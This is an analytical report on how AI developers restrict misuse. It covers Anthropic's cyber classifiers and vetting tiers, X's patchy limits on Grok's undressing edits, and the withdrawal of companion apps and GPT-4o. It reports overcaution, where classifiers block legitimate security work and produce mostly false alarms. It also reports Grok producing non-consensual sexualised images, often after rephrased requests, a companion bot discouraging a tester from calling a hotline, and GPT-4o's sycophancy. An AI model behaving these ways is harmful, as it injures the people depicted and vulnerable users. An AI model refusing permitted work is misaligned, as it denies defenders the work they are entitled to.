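Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but Iranian propagandists got access by hiding their location and registering with foreign phone numbers. When an account appears to operate from one of these countries, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans users who don't.

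### Why an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a million people use a model for security work and 100 of them are attackers. If a classifier flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 other people, so more than 99% of the people it flags will be innocent.

If investigators spent ten minutes on each flagged account, they would need about 1,700 hours to find the 95 attackers. If the company banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would lose about 105 legitimate customers for each attacker.

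The company could set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but the classifier caught only 60% of attackers, it would flag 60 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, and miss the other 40 attackers.

A second detector that used different evidence could help more. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 90 attackers and 100 innocent people. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, because people who test networks for a living do much the same things as attackers. The main difference is that the testers have permission.

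Anthropic has accepted many false alarms. Its public models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In a typical case described by AppSec Santa (2026), Claude Code refused to help the writer analyse malware that targeted Claude Code itself, and pointed the writer to an application form for security professionals.

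When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. This makes false alarms less damaging, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that customers who reach the model through their own software have to set up this fallback themselves.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

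### Checking the person as well as the request

Both of the 2025 attackers claimed to have permission for their work. Such claims can still deceive newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Vetting lets the company check who customers are before they start, so less depends on what they tell the model.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, in April 2026. By early June, about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A week later, the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

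The November 2026 release followed the same plan. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for approved security teams and life scientists.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
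|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team | authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | organisations | up to 25 | none |

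Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for Red Team access must show evidence of their security work and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized level together with the US government. It still forbids extortion and several other uses at every level, and it normally keeps users' data to look for misuse.

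Vetting does little good if a thief can use an approved customer's key. The two higher levels therefore require customers to turn off API keys. Defense customers can use keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would probably have shortened the three-week misuse of a stolen key, unless the thief could keep stealing new ones.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as an "identity and trust-based framework". Approved users face fewer obstacles in defensive work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. The company also makes versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

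The two companies differed most in the spring of 2026. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while only about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI's approach gave more defenders access to its tools but meant the company had to check and monitor more people. The schemes have since become more alike, as Anthropic now accepts individuals at the Defense level.

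### Attackers who move on

A ban may only delay a determined user. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Banned users can also switch to a downloadable model, which they can run on their own computers without an account.

Anthropic expects the banned fake-news producer in Bangladesh to open new accounts, and has built detectors to recognise that person's methods. When networks of accounts copy its models, it tries to trace the accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together.

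The company also has evidence that safeguards can make an attacker give up on a model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but stopped because the safeguards got in the way. Its employees then turned to Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic still offered, and to another American company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A developer that adds safeguards only to its newest model may be sending attackers to its previous one.

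Still, moving to a weaker model can make an attack slower or less likely to succeed. How much this hinders attackers depends on how far the best unprotected model lags behind the protected one, and that gap may close.

### Defenders who lose access

Restrictions also affect defenders, many of whom were getting high refusal rates from the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argued that Anthropic must continue to give vetted teams access to Mythos-class models so that they can keep up with attackers.

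Even approved customers can lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and later restored access. The suspension frustrated its security customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

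Some defenders may never qualify for vetted access, and a capable security team could be refused because of where it is based. When Anthropic reviews an application, it considers the laws of the country where the organisation works and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

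Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares vetting with the rules that make banks identify their customers and understand what they do. The law can hold a bank responsible for ignoring what its customers do with their money, and AI companies may face similar rules, which suggests why a developer might accept the inconvenience of vetting.

Anthropic replies that defenders have several ways to use its models. Its public models can review code and fix known weaknesses without special approval. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, even if they have not joined the verification programme. On 30 November the company extended access to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).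 But Anthropic warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

### What outsiders can check

Here too, most of the evidence comes from the developer, Anthropic, which also sells the vetted access. The company describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical misuse, so readers can't tell from them how common such attacks are or what share of them the company catches.

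Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos. That fits its view that safeguards and vetting work, but the evidence is limited. Fable was not public until 9 June, and the suspension followed within days. The report covers activity only up to August, and it would not include attackers who escaped detection.

Outsiders can confirm some details. Other companies can search their records for the published indicators. Microsoft described one of the Russian group's methods in its own July 2026 report, and the researchers who sent the tip about the radio propaganda independently confirmed who was behind it. This is good evidence that the operations were real, but outsiders can learn little from it about how many innocent customers the classifiers blocked.

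Government testers can examine the models directly, as when OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards. Such tests can show whether a safeguard resists a skilled attacker. To judge the bans as well, outsiders would need to know how long each banned attacker had been active and how many bans the company reversed on appeal.

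## Grok's image editing: restrictions that left gaps

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Grok had an account on X, and anyone could reply to a photograph there, ask Grok to alter it and see the new picture appear. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress the people in the photographs, most of them women and some of them children. Because Grok posted the results in public, outsiders could count much of this misuse, unlike criminals' successes with Claude, which happen in private. X announced three restrictions within a week, but each left other ways to get such pictures from Grok.

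### Nine days and 4.4 million images

The previous summer, xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). People could already edit pictures that others had posted on X, but in the phone app they had to press and hold an image to find the option. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported that by 26 December, X's website showed an edit button whenever a user moved the mouse over an image.

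Musk promoted the feature, and on 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. A visible button and a famous promoter can multiply this kind of use without any change to the model.

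Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), examined everything Grok's account posted in 24 hours. Bloomberg published the result, which *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) also describes. Oh counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of the account's output. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. One day's count is weak evidence of the average over a longer period, and later estimates for the whole episode were higher.

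For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The group also found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which staff reviewed by hand. That scales up to 23,338 images, though with so few cases in the sample, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

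Conger and colleagues reached a lower total of 1.8 million, partly because they counted only sexualised images of women and chose a cautious estimate. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by eye.

These totals don't measure how many people were undressed against their will. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, and its definition of a sexualised image includes images of anyone in swimwear. Some users were surely altering pictures of themselves or generating images of imaginary people. But even if nine in ten of the 3 million images were harmless, users would still have made 300,000 harmful ones in 11 days.

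### Limits by payment, clothing and country

X first put the feature behind a paywall. On 9 January 2026 (8 January, according to Conger and colleagues), Grok's account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The British prime minister's spokesperson said X had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". Subscribers have card details on file, which in theory makes an abuser easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also said the change did not limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose pictures users had sexualised, said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

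The paywall sharply reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. But it applied only to public requests to Grok's account. Free users could still edit images with the edit button on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the app, TechSpot (2026) reported. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

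On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, including subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal, both through Grok's account and through the version of Grok built into X. Kapoor (2026) quotes the statement in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

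The block applied in Britain, among other countries, but reporters from The Verge found that they could still undress real women in photographs there and put them in sexual poses, TechSpot reports. They used free accounts on the apps and websites of X and Grok, and often only had to rephrase the request. Conger and colleagues found that elsewhere, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but would produce leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

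The Guardian's reporters used the separate Grok app to turn photographs of fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. Diciu, who covered the test for the British broadcaster LBC, reported that they could then post the clips on X with no sign of moderation. X had stopped its own chatbot from publishing such material but still let users upload it.

| Way to reach Grok | Subscribers only (9 January) | No editing of real people into revealing clothing (14 January) | No such images where they are illegal (14 January) |
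|---|---|---|---|
| Public request to Grok's account on X | covered | covered | covered |
| Editing tools and Grok inside X | edit button still free | not named in the announcement | covered, but testers in Britain got round it |
| Separate Grok app and website | app still free | not covered | not named in the announcement |

A block by country is also weak because it normally depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the photograph. Somebody in a country without such a law could still make pictures of a woman in Manchester, and her colleagues could see them.

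### The same model by another route

X applied most of its controls to only one of the several ways people could use Grok's image editing. A rule that checks public requests to an account does not affect requests made through a website. Microsoft avoided this problem in 2023 when it limited the length of Bing conversations, because the limit applied to every session and users had no other version of Bing without it.

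A developer can cover every route by training the model to refuse, or by running a classifier on each finished image before any app or website receives it. xAI sold a mode for adult content, so it had a commercial reason to avoid a blanket rule against sexual images. But it could have banned only the sexualising of uploaded photographs of people, since the system has the original photograph and can detect that it shows a person. This narrower rule would still allow invented characters, though it would also block some harmless edits, such as a subscriber trying a swimsuit on her own picture.

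Closing the public route still had some value. Women found fewer altered pictures of themselves beneath their own posts, where all their followers could see them. According to *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, edits made with the button stay out of the public feed unless someone shares them.

It also made the problem harder to measure. The large counts all used images that Grok's account had posted publicly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the account made 500,000 sexualised images a day and a restriction stopped 90% of them. If users made a third of the blocked images in the app instead, the true total would fall by 60%, to 200,000. Researchers who watched only the public account would report a drop of 90%. Only X and xAI could have counted images across all the routes.

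### What later tests found

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had found that about half of 20,000 images posted by Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added safeguards. The paywall alone might have reduced the number of images without changing that share, so X had probably begun to block some requests before it announced anything.

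The same group found far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app. Euronews reports that the group examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The finding does not show how often Grok refused requests or how many of the images showed real people.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, to measure how often it complied. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

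| Dates (2026) | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter said that a colleague had suffered abuse as a child and would hate the picture, and Grok produced it. Grok made more pictures after the reporter added that the man had seen the images and was crying.

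The lower figure in late January is weak evidence of improvement. With so few requests, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and the two batches may not have been equally difficult. Some requests also failed without a refusal, when Grok returned an error or a picture of somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. A chatbot usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an edit, but these users said outright that the person had not. The rivals' refusals show that developers already knew how to handle such requests.

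Later reports contain fewer numbers. They show that the safeguards still had gaps, but not whether the gaps were smaller than in January. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links that the magazine had uncovered, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

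### Who X holds responsible

X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and points to the restrictions it introduced. On 14 January Musk invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation. He also wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, "Literally zero". The estimate of 23,000 covered sexualised images of children, including children in underwear or swimwear, so his statement neither contradicts nor addresses it. When Reuters sent detailed questions, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

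Musk mainly argues that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. He said that anyone who used it to create illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user over sexual images of children while xAI was itself being sued over the same problem.

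Users chose to make these requests, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter some of them. But legal action comes after the picture exists, and it requires the company to identify the user. Unlike an ordinary upload service, Grok made the images and, in public replies, published them, and xAI could have prevented both steps.

### The duty to assess risk before launch

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, require the largest platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

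The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU. It is also examining whether X met its duty to write a separate risk assessment and send it to the Commission before releasing a feature with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks.

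The timing of that second duty matters because platforms report on their risks once a year, and Grok's account posted more than 4 million images within two weeks of the edit button appearing on X's website. An annual report could have described the harm only long after it happened. X could also have foreseen the harm without usage data, because apps for undressing people in photographs had existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

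Suzanne Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Her article about the forthcoming study, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), adds that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The reports' measures for protecting minors were mainly age checks and controls on children's access to the platform, which would not protect a child whose photograph an adult had uploaded.

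Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that each is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. She therefore rejects the argument, which X could try to make, that Grok is a separate product and falls outside its reports. If she is right, X's assessment, like its restrictions, left out a part of the system that users could reach. This is a scholar's reading of the law, and the Commission has not yet ruled on it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI separately covers what the developer of a model must assess.

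### Two open cases and a new ban

The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026). By early December it seems to have published no preliminary findings in the case. In a similar case against Meta, which began in April 2024, the Commission preliminarily found on 3 December that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. Meta can now reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Grok case moved at the same pace as Meta's, preliminary findings would arrive in the second half of 2028.

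Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, but decided on 3 February that the company was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with one another, search the web or produce pornography (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Ofcom's case therefore covers Grok on X but not Grok's separate app and website, which produced some of the most explicit images.

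In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok on X with its own accounts and devices. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed this fault, which was unrelated to the Grok reports. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice against X by 14 October, and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a service.

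An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions will help more than vigorous enforcement of existing law. She reads that law as having required X to assess Grok before any of these images appeared.

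## Companion apps: the cost of taking something away

X's limits on Grok took a tool away from some users to protect other people. When a developer limits a companion app, a chatbot built for lasting friendship or romance, it takes something away from the people it wants to protect, some of whom depend on the app. Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI have all done this. OpenAI did it twice with GPT-4o, a model in its general assistant, ChatGPT, that some people treated as a companion.

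| Withdrawal | Notice | Phase-out | Offered instead | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | none | none | the same companion without it | after seven weeks, for older accounts |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 27 days | shrinking daily time limit | interactive stories, videos | none |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | none | none | GPT-5 | within 24 hours, for paying users |
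| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | only for business and education customers | newer models with adjustable tone | none |

### Replika changes the subject

Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and subscribers could engage in sexual role-play with it. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had previously flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

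The regulator was worried about children in Italy, but the company's response affected adults everywhere. Users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their old companion. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". This helped people who were already attached to the old version without letting later customers become attached to it. A child who had joined in January with a false birth date could also have gotten the old companion back, unless the new age checks caught them.

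### Grief, distress and refunds

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotion in each post and a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" to find mentions of mental-health problems.

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
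| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the reaction. The reaction lasted nearly a month. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. In 60, users connected their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40, to a feeling of having lost it altogether.

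The evidence of damage to mental health is weaker. The fivefold rise rests on 63 posts, between two and three a day, and one distressed person could have written several of them. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds. When the researchers checked 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental-health struggles, though in 32 of those the writer blamed the changes to Replika. Forum posts also leave out anyone who suffered without writing about it. The study therefore doesn't establish what share of Replika's users were harmed or, because the data stop in February, whether the March restoration helped.

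To test cause and effect more directly, the team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a 100-point scale. Those who imagined an unchanged companion averaged 8 points, and those who imagined one that had turned cold averaged 51. When the imagined update came with an option to return to the old version, the average for the cold companion fell to 39. But the same option raised the average for the unchanged companion from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made users suspect a hidden difference.

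Users expected some loss even when the companion improved. In another experiment, with 302 users, a companion that had only become better at understanding language scored 21, compared with 14 for an unchanged one. These scores are based on guesses about an imaginary event, and people may cope better or worse than they expect. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). These respondents came from Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather.

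### Character.AI's four-week phase-out

Character.AI let users talk to more than 10 million characters that other users had created. The company claimed the platform was safe for users aged 13 and over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had taken his own life after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that reporters then found many characters devoted to suicide. One discouraged a tester from contacting a hotline. Other families also sued.

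On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and use Stories, a new feature in which they choose the characters and steer the plot. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries.

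The effect of a two-hour daily limit depends on how much someone uses the app. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, mentions reports of teenagers who spent as long as seven hours a day on it. A teenager at that level immediately lost five hours a day. One who chatted for half an hour each evening would have been unaffected until the limit fell below 30 minutes.

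### Guessing who is under 18

Users previously entered their own date of birth, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns is easy to falsify. The new system predicts a user's age from their behaviour on the platform and immediately moves anyone it judges to be under 18 to the restricted version. According to PiunikaWeb, an adult who wants to return can submit a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, and then an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive.

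Character.AI does not seem to have published error rates for any of these steps. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb found adults complaining that they had been warned about losing chat but had no way to verify their age, although some may not have been flagged. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes weak enforcement and anecdotal signs that young people were still getting in. Neither source gives a rate, but both kinds of mistake matter because the platform is so large. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that it had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18.

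Suppose 2 million of the 20 million were minors, and the software missed 10% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of adults. Then 200,000 minors would keep their access and 900,000 adults would lose theirs until they proved their age. Character.AI could make the software stricter to catch more minors, but it would then ask more adults for a selfie or a passport.

### Where the teenagers went

Nobody appears to have measured this. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier protections, such as filtered characters and limits on romantic conversations. He expected it to lose more but would not guess how many teenagers would leave and how many would take up the new features, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Some teenagers may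 have found a rival app or lied about their age.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that the most common reason teenagers gave for cutting down was realising that the app was harming their lives. Others drifted away after making friends, and some quit because the filters had become annoying. "When even hugs started getting blocked," one wrote, "it got too irritating and I ended up quitting." The study cannot show how often restrictions lead people to quit or what they do next.

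*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a later study of teenagers' reliance on such chatbots, found that some people felt the age limit had taken away something that helped them cope. They wanted time to adjust and a replacement. Some argued for removing only the sexual content, since many teenagers used the apps mainly for comfort and creativity. Replika tried roughly that with adults, and users still grieved. Even free users, who had never had access to erotic role-play, complained that their companion's personality had changed.

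Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the restriction. It blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The loss of teenage users may have reduced its income, but its finances were poor well before that. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, and its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

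### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI had already rolled back an April update that made GPT-4o flattering.

Some protesters were grieving, while others had practical objections. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment or companionship in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around the model's habits, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". By contrast, a Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares the model to a friend of the heart and writes, "I cried all morning."

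On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* converts this into about 800,000 people, assuming 800 million users in total. The percentage is small partly because OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers, while the total presumably includes free users. The daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o on some days but not others. OpenAI did not say how many of the remaining users were emotionally attached, and its October 2025 estimate of attachment covered ChatGPT as a whole.

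OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people still used it and newer models had improved in the ways its users had asked for. Customers could now pick a style such as Friendly and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. They kept their old conversations, which continued with a newer model. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people, but in the announcement it offered no help for anyone more seriously upset.

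According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Ordinary subscribers lost access seven weeks earlier. Developers could still use the model through the API.

### Does a slower withdrawal do less harm?

The argument for removing a product quickly is that vulnerable people remain exposed for as long as it is available. For Character.AI, the evidence includes the allegations in the families' lawsuits and the reporters' tests. A young user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also described telling a chatbot they were underage, and said it continued using sexual language. For Replika, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, well before the removal, in which users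 felt they had to look after their chatbot's needs and emotions. If the attachment is unhealthy, keeping the product available allows it to grow stronger and more people to become attached. None of these sources measures how often serious harm occurs.

On the other side, De Freitas and colleagues provide reasonably good evidence that sudden changes cause grief. For GPT-4o, the evidence is mostly complaints. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) draws on over 57,000 posts and records objections to the notice period, the pace of retirement and the readiness of the replacements, but a count of objections doesn't show how many people became ill. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reported in March 2026 that there was no known published study testing the protesters' claims about the models. Its title contradicts the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold.

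These studies show that withdrawal can hurt, but none compares a sudden withdrawal with a gradual one, so there is little evidence that a gradual one hurts less. A phase-out also exposes users to the chatbot for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously harms one teenager a day and that removing it overnight would harm 40. A 27-day phase-out that halved the second number would spare 20 people but harm up to 27 others, or fewer if the time limits also reduced the daily harm. A two-week phase-out with the same benefit would spare 20 and harm at most 14.

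The risk that users will move to less guarded products is real, but nobody has measured it. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 Reddit posts and found people moving their companions from one service to another. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users built their own versions of it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those versions would probably lack protections that are part of ChatGPT rather than the model, such as the rerouting of sensitive conversations.

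The case for removing chatbots quickly seems stronger for minors on Character.AI. The alleged harm of keeping them includes deaths, although the distress of losing them is better documented. The four-week phase-out was short, but that matters less than the year that passed between Garcia's lawsuit and the announcement, even though the company added other protections during that year. The GPT-4o case is less clear. OpenAI restored the model for six more months even though it had scored far worse for sycophancy than its replacement, and the customers who had asked for it back were the ones who liked its warmth most. But many of them were adults with work to finish, and a stated end date in August would have given them time to do so without leaving them unsure how long the model would remain available.

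### Notice, tapering and export

Advance notice gives people time to finish a project, find other support or say goodbye. It also gives them time to build a copy, and gives minors time to work out how to pass as adults. Notice probably helps most when it makes clear that the ending is final. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could get their companion back kept trying to repair it, while those who accepted the loss tended to reflect on it and move on. One user knew that the companion would "glitch, and die again" but kept feeding old conversations into new chats.

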